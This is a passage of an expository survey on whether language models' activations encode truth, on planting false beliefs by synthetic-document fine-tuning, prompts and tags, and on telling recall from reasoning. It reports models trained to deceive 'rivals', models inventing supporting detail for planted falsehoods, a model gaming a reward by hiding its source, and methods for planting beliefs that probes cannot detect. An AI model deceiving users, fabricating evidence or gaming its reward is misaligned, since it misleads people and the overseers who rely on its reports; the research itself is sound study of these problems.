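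Comparisons of numbers cause a similar problem. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes that Marks and Tegmark published with a classifier that sees only the words of each statement. On most of the truth datasets, this classifier does barely better than guessing. But when it has learned from statements such as "seventy is larger than sixty", it gets all the "smaller than" statements wrong, because reversing the comparison makes true statements false and false ones true. The probe for a model with 13 billion weights did almost as badly, with 7% right, and the probe for a 70-billion-weight model got 55%. When the training examples included both "larger than" and "smaller than", the probes for both models could tell correct Spanish–English translations from incorrect ones with 97% accuracy, against 49% for the classifier that sees only the words. This transfer from arithmetic to Spanish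 vocabulary is impressive, and it required training examples in which word associations did not predict truth.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that other probes often fail when applied to a new task, and presents this as evidence that models have no universal signal for truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, think this conclusion is too strong, because a probe fitted on one kind of statement may have missed the direction that all kinds share. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes fitted on definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics each worked on the others, but they scored about 0.55, little better than chance, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe fitted on all these cases together worked on them all, so a shared direction exists, but a researcher might not find it from a list of plain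 facts.

### Four other things a probe might read

Truth goes together with several other properties in almost any list of labelled statements. Each of them predicts a different mistake:

| The probe reads | Statements that would separate this from truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood: how predictable the words are | Predictable falsehoods and surprising truths |
| Familiarity: whether the model has met such names or wording before | Obscure truths, and well-known truths in odd wording |
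| Consensus: what most writers say | Common misconceptions |
| Coherence: how well a claim fits the text around it | The same false claim alone and after a passage that implies it |

The method used to separate grammaticality from probability would also work for truth. Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones, so *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that had detected only probability would then do no better than chance on new sentences.

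Familiarity of wording clearly matters. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, put them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They fitted new probes to each version, so that a failure would reflect the activations and not an outdated probe. They measured how unusual the wording was by its *perplexity*,

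exp(−average log probability of each word),

which is about 20 if the model is as unsure at each step as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking score on simple statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose. The largest model they tested, with 70 billion weights, lost the most on these statements.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models classify statements as true by their superficial resemblance to training text. That is a strong conclusion for this evidence, because typos also make a sentence harder to understand, for people as well as models. Translation worsened the scores even though the model assigned the translations no lower probability, and scores for topics with more familiar wording weren't reliably more robust. Negation didn't worsen the scores once the probe was refitted, which suggests that the earlier failures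 on "not" came at least partly from how the probes were fitted.

The possibility that a probe tracks consensus rather than truth is the hardest to rule out. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and those are mostly statements that everyone accepts. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that one statement labelled true in the data, that humans have five senses, is at best debatable. Where such labels are wrong, a probe that tracks popular opinion scores better than one that tracks truth. Haller and colleagues tested probes on questions about common misconceptions, and the probes separated correct answers from tempting wrong ones fairly well, but those probes had been fitted on misconceptions too. A stricter control would fit a probe on ordinary facts and then test it on misconceptions. Even that would not rule out a probe that tracks what *reliable* sources say,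 since the models' training data also includes debunkings of misconceptions.

Results on fiction give the coherence reading some support. Ying and colleagues found that a probe fitted on facts about the real world also marks statements like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. This makes it hard to answer Shanahan's point about Frodo with such a probe, since it classifies statements about him as true along with statements about the Moon landing. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) finds that truth directions are sensitive to context, so whether a probe marks a claim as true may depend on the text before it.

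Demanding that the probe itself be coherent doesn't solve the problem. One method uses no labels and requires only that a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1 and differ from each other. Levinstein and Herrmann note that this also holds for "x is true and commonly believed". If P stands for "commonly believed", then

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1,

whatever P is. When they tried the method on LLaMA 30B, the probes came close to perfect coherence and were right only 50% to 57% of the time. Most had learned to spot which sentence contained the "not".

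### Bikini Bottom and Norminsk

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests the role of familiarity using claims that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some are about well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others use made-up names that should not appear in any model's training data, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The method, called P-StaT, treats some of these claims as true and counts how many real truths a model stops accepting as a result. The study covers 21 open models and three subjects: cities, medical treatments and word meanings.

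In one version, the experimenters put 100 fictional or made-up statements before a question about a real statement. In the other, they relabelled such statements as true and refitted the probe.

| Real truths no longer accepted (median model) | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Asked, after fictional statements | 27% | 34% |
| Asked, after made-up statements (two kinds) | 51% and 53% | 49% and 67% |
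| Probe refitted, any condition | under 2% | under 8% |

When the researchers questioned the models, unfamiliar claims led them to give up more truths than familiar ones did, though the difference was smaller for medical treatments. However, the models could also answer "neither true nor false", which counted as giving up a truth. A model that has just read a hundred sentences about invented places like Norminsk may reasonably suspect that the next city is invented too.

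The low figures for probes show that the boundary around the real truths barely moves when made-up statements are added to them. They don't show that the models' beliefs are stable, because refitting a probe changes nothing in the model. The steady boundary seems to count against the idea that probes track only familiarity. On average, true statements were the most predictable to the models, followed by false ones, fiction and made-up ones, so no single cut-off on that scale could group the true and made-up statements together and leave out the false ones. But the figures count only real truths that a probe stops classifying as true, so a probe that began to classify every statement as true would look perfectly stable.

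### What the model is supposed to say

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) added another alternative to the list, the answer that the situation calls for. In the paper's game, the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and then either an "ally" or a "rival" asks for it. Training rewards the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. One version of Google's Gemma 2 9B learned to deceive rivals every time.

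A probe fitted on conversations with allies had a ranking score of 0.006 for detecting the true value in conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score is not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth. With allies, the true value and the value the model should give are identical, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could learn either one. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe's scores for the two must add up to exactly 1. The first probe therefore scored 0.994 for detecting the value the model should give.

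The usual checks don't reveal the problem. For one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, two probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The second Gemma probe had about twice as many examples, so Jayabahu can't say how much of the improvement came from mixing the conversations. The probe may also have detected a copy of the secret from the prompt. In a harder variant, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe on Gemma detected nothing in the first 16 layers, but its score rose to 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that the model had computed the answer. This is about as close as a probe has come to detecting truth rather than memory, but the facts were still in the prompt.

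Lists of plain facts have the same weakness as conversations with allies, since the true answer is also the one that a helpful assistant should give. (What happens when developers train a model to say something false, or ask it to play a role, is a separate question.)

### When the probe and the answer disagree

Probes are sometimes more accurate than the model's own answers, but this need not mean the model is being deceptive. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of disagreement between probes and outputs. In *confabulation*, the model gives an answer although its activations don't clearly favour either one. In *deception*, the activations clearly favour one answer and the model gives the other. In *heterogeneity*, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the output on others, so combining them can be more accurate than using either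 alone. In many cases, the probe was more accurate because it was better calibrated about uncertain answers, rather than because it was confidently right more often.

People also fitted the probe to the correct labels, which gave it help that the model lacks. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are excellent and rest entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs. They would count as his beliefs only if he used them when buying shares.

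So researchers change the activations along a truth direction and check whether the model's answers change. Ravfogel and colleagues raised the probability of correct answers about languages this way. Ying and colleagues did the same with directions specific to one kind of statement, but the general direction made answers slightly worse. In the Gemma model that always deceived rivals, changing the activations along the direction from which the secret could be read perfectly produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. A model's activations can evidently contain information about truth that has little effect on its answers. In other cases, the truth signal changes with the answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe at the start of a dialogue with Qwen2.5-7B and left it unchanged while the user replied, and the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept.

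### A high score for Fermat's Last Theorem

Suppose a probe gives "Fermat's Last Theorem is true" a score of 0.99, and the probe has also passed tests with negations, improbable truths and common misconceptions. The score would then be good evidence that the model treats the sentence as more than a memorised string of words, because the activations for the theorem would fall with those for claims that people accept rather than reject. The score wouldn't show that the model can explain or prove the theorem, and it would measure the probe's confidence rather than the model's.

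The probe's result would also not be independent support for the theorem. If the toy model is a fair guide, the signal comes from comparing a claim with what the model has memorised, so for a memorised claim the probe mostly reads the same memory that produced the answer. It can therefore detect an answer that differs from what the model has stored, but not an error in the stored claim itself.

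## Does a model come to believe what it is trained or told to say?

A typical memorised claim is true, widely repeated and what a helpful assistant ought to say, so a test that a model passes may be detecting any of these properties. Experimenters can separate them by planting a false claim in a copy of the model. They then know where the claim came from and that it is false, and they can put the same questions to an unaltered copy. If the altered copy programs an oven to use a false baking temperature that was planted, it can't have worked that temperature out from the rest of its training text, nearly all of which contradicts it.

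Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims and measured their *belief depth*, meaning how closely a planted claim behaves like one the model learned in its original training. Belief depth has three parts:

- *Generality*: the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning, even where nobody has mentioned it.
- *Robustness*: the claim survives when the model examines it or someone argues against it.
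- *Internal representation*: the activations for the claim resemble those for things the model knows.

Robustness is the main addition to Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for a belief, because a model can use a claim and still drop it at the first objection.

The researchers sorted the claims by how plausible they would seem to the model. The model's *cutoff* is the date its training text ends.

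| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious: contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (about 230 °C), not 350 °F (about 175 °C) |
| Subtle: a technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs within days |

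The cake-baking tip is in the same class as the claims that gravity follows an inverse cube law and that Western intelligence agencies faked the Berlin Wall. Recipes everywhere contradict the tip, and the planted version also recommends frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.

### Three ways to plant a claim

For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, with supporting evidence and likely consequences. They then tried three methods of getting this description into Llama 3.3 70B.

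The simplest method was prompting. Another model wrote 20 sets of instructions, each as convincing as possible, and the researchers put the most effective one at the start of every conversation. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The second method, AlphaEdit, changes the weights directly. It looks for a layer that holds the existing fact and alters that layer so that the activations for the subject, "the optimal temperature for cake baking", lead to "450" instead of "350". The researchers had to break each description into many one-sentence replacements like this.

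The third was *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF). A language model wrote 40,000 documents that all took the claim for granted, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The documents totalled about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and cost roughly $80 per claim to generate. The researchers then trained Llama to predict them word by word, much as in its original training. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, because otherwise Llama brought up the planted claim in unrelated conversations.

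### Putting the cake to use

Slocum and colleagues tested generality with tasks whose answers depend on the claim. For the cake claim, the tasks included writing a program for a smart oven, answering a question about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Maintenance spending depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the planted claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

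Both prompting and SDF passed. The models used most of the planted claims in practical tasks, though they used the egregious ones less. They also applied the claims when answering questions several steps removed from them. SDF also worked when the researchers asked their direct questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

AlphaEdit largely failed. It often planted one aspect of a claim without the rest, and more rewrites of each sentence didn't help. One reason is that it treats a fact as a link from a subject to an object, while a claim such as "the amendment passed by a surprisingly narrow margin" makes little sense without its context. When the researchers added the context, the activations at the subject's last word reflected the whole sentence so far, and AlphaEdit linked the new fact to that mixture instead of to the subject. The evidence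 that a model stores a fact across several layers, with redundant routes to it, also suggests that an edit in a single place would work poorly.

Variety in the documents mattered for the same reason it did with Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. A model trained on 40,000 rewordings of one description, instead of the 40,000 varied documents, answered direct questions about as well but used the claim much less in indirect tasks.

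Some of these passes may involve less reasoning than they seem to. One planted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, as a fictional Dr Elena Marconi had discovered in 2018. Asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the SDF model recommended it and cited Marconi, a brain-scanning study at Stanford and an analysis of 14 million trades, all of which came from the planted description. The judge's instructions for estimates also told it to look for specific false details stated as fact, so a model could pass by reciting its documents in a new setting, without drawing any new conclusion. A planted law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, which is better evidence of reasoning if none of the documents had mentioned this.

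The prompted model also recommended the psychology courses, citing the same doctor and 14 million trades, both of which it could read in its prompt. The tests of generality therefore can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is only acting as if it does.

### Four rounds with a sceptic

The robustness tests did separate them. In one, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find errors in a passage that stated the claim. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns.

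In the Kansas example, voters actually rejected the amendment, with 59% against. When told about its false training, the prompted model immediately gave the correct result, but the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, "according to verified information". Asked to find the falsehood in a passage containing that claim, the SDF model disputed a minor point about a related abortion ban and did not flag the result. Across the 24 claims, the prompted and AlphaEdit models dropped the false claims when challenged, while the SDF models kept them, except for some of the egregious ones.

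The debates were a weaker test than they sound. In the published Kansas example, the opponent argues at length that such a narrow win could not have had such immediate legal effects, but never tells the SDF model the actual result. A model with a true belief should also stand firm against a bad argument.

SDF models abandoned the planted claims much more often when a simulated web search returned a full account of the true events. But for most kinds of claim, an unaltered model was about as likely to accept the false account when the same search returned it. The result therefore mainly shows how far these models defer to an authoritative text in their context, even when it contradicts their genuine knowledge.

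A model can also accept a claim in one setting and reject it in another. The model with the planted inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When the researchers showed models full true and false descriptions of an egregious claim and asked which was right, neither prompting nor SDF made them consistently favour the false one.

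### Does thinking for longer help?

Slocum and colleagues tested whether more reasoning would weaken planted claims. They planted six of the claims, including the one about the cake, in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, to analyse the question more and more rigorously, or to think aloud for anything from five seconds to a full working day. They also cut off or extended its reasoning to fixed lengths of up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which the model only repeated itself. None of this consistently weakened the planted claims.

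One of Qwen's chains of thought includes the common advice to bake at 350 °F but still settles on 450 °F. The model had retained both temperatures, and longer reasoning didn't lead it to the true one. Switches between the true and false claims, in either direction, occurred in at most 10% of the chains of thought on any topic.

The researchers suggest that training in reasoning doesn't teach models to question what they firmly believe. A simpler explanation for some claims is that reasoning can't check them. A model without web search can't work out how Kansas voted. It can only compare one memory with another, and the fine-tuning has just strengthened the wrong one. The cake claim is a fairer test, because a model that knows how batter sets and browns has some reason to doubt 450 °F.

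### Falsehoods that a probe can't find

To test the third part of belief depth, the researchers fitted an ordinary truth probe to 200 statements of general knowledge and applied it to each planted claim and the true claim it replaced. A planted claim counted as successful only if the probe classified it as true and the true claim as false. Both prompting and SDF usually achieved this, except with the most egregious claims.

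This probe is hard to trust as a test of belief, because the prompted model passed it but dropped its claims when challenged. The probe may have been detecting that a claim fitted the prompt, much as other probes mark statements about Frodo as true.

A stricter test looked for *any* direction in the activations that would expose the planted claims. The researchers planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 other topics on which they had planted nothing. They fitted a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. This time the examples included planted falsehoods labelled "false", so the probe could learn whatever distinguished them from real knowledge. The researchers included the planted truths to keep the probe from simply detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents.

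This probe exposed most of the planted falsehoods. But it failed on all five SDF claims dated after the cutoff and on three of the five about events shortly before it. In the activations that the researchers examined, no weighted sum reliably told these eight falsehoods from things the model really knew. (Some more complicated function of the activations might.)

This fits the idea that a truth signal comes from comparing a claim with stored facts, since the model has no stored facts that contradict a false report about events after its training text ends. The researchers had also chosen surprising real events and planted accounts in which they didn't happen, so the unaltered model already found many of the claims plausible. The published list of false claims may contain an error, because it includes an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025 that did take place. The model's training text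 ended before the attack, so this hardly affects how to interpret the probe result.

Even when the probe flags a claim, the model may still believe it. When researchers examined the features such a probe relied on, they found that some responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal rather than unusual. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise claims that the documents described as surprising.

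SDF implanted false claims more deeply when they were more plausible, as measured by the probability the unaltered model assigned to the false answer to a two-way question. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims.

### Forty thousand documents marked "false"

According to the 2024 account of where immediate answers come from, passages from trustworthy-looking sources have more influence. Slocum and colleagues tested a similar idea by rewriting the documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and respected, believable but fictional, or absent. These changes made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the claims on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause isn't clear. It mattered much more that the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with the description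 they were based on.

Since all 40,000 documents agreed, the experiment doesn't show what a model learns when a reliable source and an unreliable one disagree. But the planted documents competed with everything about baking in the model's earlier training data, and impressive names gave them no advantage.

The researchers then put a notice at the top of every document saying that someone had made it up to get language models to believe something false. In another version, they listed exactly which parts were false. The models could understand these warnings. When asked whether such a document was trustworthy, they pointed to the notice and said no. But training on the documents still planted the claims, and the warnings had little effect on the models' later answers except when the claims were egregious.

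So a model's ability to judge a source doesn't stop it from absorbing what the source says, at least in these models and with so much repetition. Across models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger ones believed the planted claims at least as much as smaller ones. The most capable family tested, GPT-4.1, is well behind current models, and the researchers are unsure whether the method will keep working.

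### Darwin and the aether

People also ask models to say false things by giving them a role. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, a respected theory at the time. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such role-playing changes which claims the model represents as true.

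The experiment used 15 characters: ten historical figures, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each character had 120 false statements that they would have believed and 120 on similar topics that they would have rejected. If only the first group moves towards "true", the model hasn't just become more credulous in general.

The researchers induced the characters in four ways:

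- a prompt describing the character;
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt, without the character's name;
- fine-tuning on 300 answers in character;
- *Open Character Training*, which trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's voice and worldview, and then trains it on descriptions of itself in character.

For comparison, they included models with *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave maliciously on many other subjects.

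They scaled their truth probe so that known falsehoods average 0 and known truths average 1. They also presented each claim as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." If the model stood by the claim, they counted the claim as *defended*. Finally, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim, to see whether the model reasoned from it.

| Llama 3.3 70B after | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
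|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe results for the smaller Qwen 3 8B followed the same order, with rises of 0.04, 0.089 and 0.15. The model defended the claims 17.3%, 41.6% and 43% of the time. It reasoned from the claims 26.4% of the time after fine-tuning on 300 answers and 53.8% after Open Character Training. Prompting and biographical examples changed what the models said but barely changed the probe readings.

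The bottom row of the table isn't strictly comparable with the others. It concerns different falsehoods, because the misaligned model isn't role-playing Darwin, and its probe score covers only claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while the other two figures cover 13 subjects. It is also unclear what the 0.124 measures, because the paper describes it in one place as the rise for claims the character believed, and elsewhere as how much more those claims rose than the ones the character rejected.

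A low rate of defence needn't mean disbelief, because language models often back down when someone questions a true statement, so the most useful comparison is between rates within one model. After fine-tuning on 300 answers, Llama defended 64.9% of the true statements its character would have accepted, 14.2% of the falsehoods the character believed, and 0.5% of the falsehoods the character rejected. It could also keep talking like Darwin while retracting its claims about the aether. The role had some influence on which falsehoods Llama defended, but it still gave up Darwin's mistakes much more readily than his true beliefs.

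Some of the difference between the studies could come from how often the training data stated the claim, so they don't establish that acting a part leaves beliefs unchanged while training on documents changes them. The 300 questions were mostly general ones, such as "Who are you?" and whether people can change. A model fine-tuned on them may never have had to assert anything about the aether, while an SDF model reads its claim in tens of thousands of documents.

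The results for Open Character Training are harder to interpret. The model defended its character's falsehoods about as often as the misaligned model defended its own, but its probe scores changed much less. It also denied modern facts unknown to its character 37.5 percentage points more often than the unaltered model did. A model that was playing a role and refused to leave it would do the same. Among the models fine-tuned on 300 answers, probe scores weakly predicted whether a model would defend a claim. These models defended about 7% of claims scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above.

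### Any claim in a tag

SDF needs a new round of training for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that believes whatever claim appears inside a special tag in its prompt. They put thousands of false claims in the tag, one at a time, and trained Qwen3-8B to predict documents that treat the tagged claim as true. They then tested the model on claims it had never seen. If it had only memorised the training claims, putting new ones in the tag would have had no effect.

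They counted an answer as belief if it relied on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the chain of thought. On simple questions, this *belief rate* was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000, every tenfold increase in the number of claims added about 0.1. (An appendix gives about 0.54 for 100 claims when it leaves out answers that cite the prompt, so the higher figures may include some that do.)

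Part of the rise comes from the model no longer saying where it got the claim. In a smaller experiment, the original model relied on the tagged claim in 30% of its answers, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8% of its answers. In Sperber's terms, it held the claim inside a validating context, "the prompt says so", and the training removed that context. Sutradhar and Roger intended this, but a person who forgets that a doubtful claim came from a stranger has no better reason to believe it.

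On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the trained model came close to models that had received a full round of SDF on the particular claim. The main exception was events after the cutoff, which it tended to attribute to the prompt. It did worse than the SDF models when the user pushed back, first by asking whether it was sure and then by saying that authoritative references stated the opposite. On one set of 80 claims, it still held the false claim after both rebuttals 47% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

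The models defended their claims with invented detail. One prompt contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that Apple's own history gives Cupertino and 1976, an OLMo-2 model trained in the same way supplied an exact founding date, a street address and a 2006 rebranding that it blamed for the confusion. When Qwen was told that Tom Hanks had retired to run a pottery business in Maine, it named the studio and the town. In another conversation, Qwen wrote that a false account of how Netflix began matched "official company sources", which it had not consulted. The invented details fit the claims well, so the answers seem to rest on wide knowledge. But a model's supporting evidence is worth little when the same process can produce it for anything in the tag.

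### Looking for the word "false"

A model might go along with a claim while its activations mark the claim as false. To check, Sutradhar and Roger used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words. For the activations h in layer l, it calculates

word scores = decode(Jₗ h),

where Jₗ is a table of numbers that estimates how a small change in those activations would affect the final ones, and "decode" is the step by which the model normally turns its final activations into words. The researchers took the ten highest-scoring words and counted those such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English and Chinese. The table gives the average count just after the model has read the claim in the tag.

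| Model | Claim in the tag | Words for falsity in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF | The false claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF | False claims planted in other models | 0.324 |
| Trained on tagged claims | New false claim | 0.013 |
| Trained on tagged claims | True | 0.010 |

The original model evidently represents the false claims as false. SDF removes this signal for the planted claim but leaves much of it for other false claims. The model trained on tagged claims shows almost no such signal for any false claim in the tag. Refitting the lens to the trained models gave the same result, so the loss of signal was not just due to the old lens failing to read the trained models.

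But the absence of "false" doesn't show that the model believes a claim. It could have learned not to evaluate anything in the tag. Training also made the model less sceptical outside the tag. For another set of false statements, placed in the prompt without the tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 after training. And the model trained on documents alone was no more likely to maintain a claim under push-back when the count for that claim was lower.

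Teaching a model one falsehood through SDF's thousands of confident documents evidently also makes it more likely to accept other things that don't exist. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called "orrenite" and the "Ondari River", were real. The average probability of "real" was 0.008 for the original model, 0.343 for models with a single planted claim, and 0.116 for the model trained on tagged claims.

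### Believing or playing a believer

A model could pass most of these tests by pretending to believe the claim. In one informal experiment, the experimenter told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly. The model then scored 100% on four earlier tests of planted beliefs, which asked about the claim directly or in multiple-choice form. A test that can't detect pretending when the instruction is explicit may also fail to detect it when fine-tuning has implicitly taught the model an instruction such as "answer like someone who believes this".

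In one of several replies, Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a claim was true, then told it to scrutinise its own views. Its apparent belief fell sharply, while the SDF models' beliefs barely moved. This supports their case, but the model may have treated the new instruction as permission to stop pretending. In the informal experiment, the pretending model kept scoring close to 100% after a similar warning about false training.

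They also created situations in which acting on the false claim would hurt somebody. A model trained to avoid harm should then stop pretending, but it would have no reason to abandon a claim it took to be true. The pretending model gave up subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff much more often than the SDF model. The strength of this evidence depends on whether models avoid harm even while pretending, which they don't always do. The informal experiment tried the same idea with the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, and no method of planting it produced harmful advice more than about 20% of the time. The fine-tuning there was lighter, and its documents may have been poor, so that failure is weak evidence about SDF at full strength.

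The most persuasive reply comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained a model to pretend. They fine-tuned it on conversations that began by stating that the facts were false and that the model must act as if they were true. When they removed this instruction, the planted claims disappeared. Training on documents that carried a warning but no instruction to pretend had left all but the egregious claims in place. Fine-tuning can therefore teach either a role or something that persists outside it, and ordinary SDF does the latter. If the result is still a role, the model plays it in every conversation, including when the stakes are high and someone asks for its honest opinion, and it is hard to say what test could distinguish such a role from a belief.

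The objection is stronger against the tag, because the tag is a constant cue that the model could learn to obey. After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, relied on the tagged claim about 90% of the time. It did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so most of its apparent belief was compliance with the tag.

Sutradhar and Roger tried to remove such citations from Qwen3-8B by training it further with a reward for relying on the claim and never mentioning the prompt. The belief rate rose, and on some tests it matched SDF. But the reward was almost the same as the measure, so the model could have earned it by learning not to mention the tag while believing the claim no more than before. They warn that this makes their behavioural results harder to trust, which is one reason they turned to the Jacobian lens. The measure failed badly in an early version of the training with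 a higher learning rate, where the model nearly stopped writing any reasoning and its belief rate reached 1.0.

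## How can one tell recall from reasoning?

Experimenters who plant a claim in a model know where the model got it, but they have to infer the source of an ordinary answer. If a chatbot solves a problem from an old exam, it may have worked out the solution or recalled it from a forum post, and the correct answer looks the same either way.

A model's written reasoning is not enough to tell whether it recalled an answer or worked it out, because models also recall simple facts better when they reason first. *Thinking to Recall* reports that reasoning helped no more on questions labelled as needing several steps than on single-step ones. So researchers also search the training text, change the question, or look for signals inside the model.

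### Searching the training text

Most developers keep their models' training text secret, so outsiders cannot search it, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes all the text it uses to train its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo answer with all 3.2 billion training documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds.

The tool is fast because it uses a sorted index. Imagine taking the text that starts at each position in the training data and putting all of these texts in alphabetical order. The longest match for a piece of the answer must then be right next to the place where that piece would go in the list, so a single lookup finds it. The tool does this for every position in the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. It then scores each match by multiplying together how common its tokens are,

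p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ),

and keeps those with the lowest scores, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long matches with unusual words. Finally, it fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance.

OLMo correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students. One line of its working, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in OLMo's fine-tuning data. But anyone solving the problem by hand might write the same line, and OLMo also had to work out that it needed this number. Liu and colleagues warn that the matching documents are neither causes of an answer nor evidence for it.

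Matches are also common when chatbots do everyday writing. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave chatbots tasks such as writing a tutorial or a film review. They compared the output with 10 terabytes of web text because they didn't have the training data. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the output belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word in the web text. The median human text for comparable tasks contained no such string. Some of the chatbots' matching strings were distinctive, but others were clichés like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

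In the same study, models also wrote news articles about real events from before and after their training text ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. The models can't have read reports of the later events, so the overlap in those articles must come from stock phrases and older news. If the earlier articles contain about as much of this material, it accounts for roughly half of their overlap. A 50-character match is therefore weak evidence of recall. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, which is very strong evidence, but only about 0.01% of the texts contained a match of at least 1,000 characters.

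Another method estimates how much each training document influenced an answer. It needs the model's weights as well as the training text, and it takes too much computation to cover trillions of tokens. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied it to two models and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematics, they usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate steps. Many demonstrated a method, and the same document often influenced the answers to several questions of the same type. This is better evidence of reasoning than failing to find the answer in the training text, because it identifies what the model relied on instead of a stored answer.

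### When the search finds nothing

A model can recite a passage even when its training text contains no exact copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted all exact copies of these passages from the training text and trained new models on the rest. The new models could still finish up to 40% of the passages.

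The researchers looked up some of these surviving passages and always found near-copies that the deletion had missed. They then deleted any stretch of text that shared even five tokens in a row with one of the passages. The new models still completed about 1% of the passages, but these were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. So if a passage has no exact match in the training data, the model may have recalled a slightly different copy, or it may not have needed to recall anything.

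They also fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged copies of a text about 250 tokens long. Even when random tokens replaced about half of each copy, a model with only 0.5 billion weights learned to complete the original word for word.

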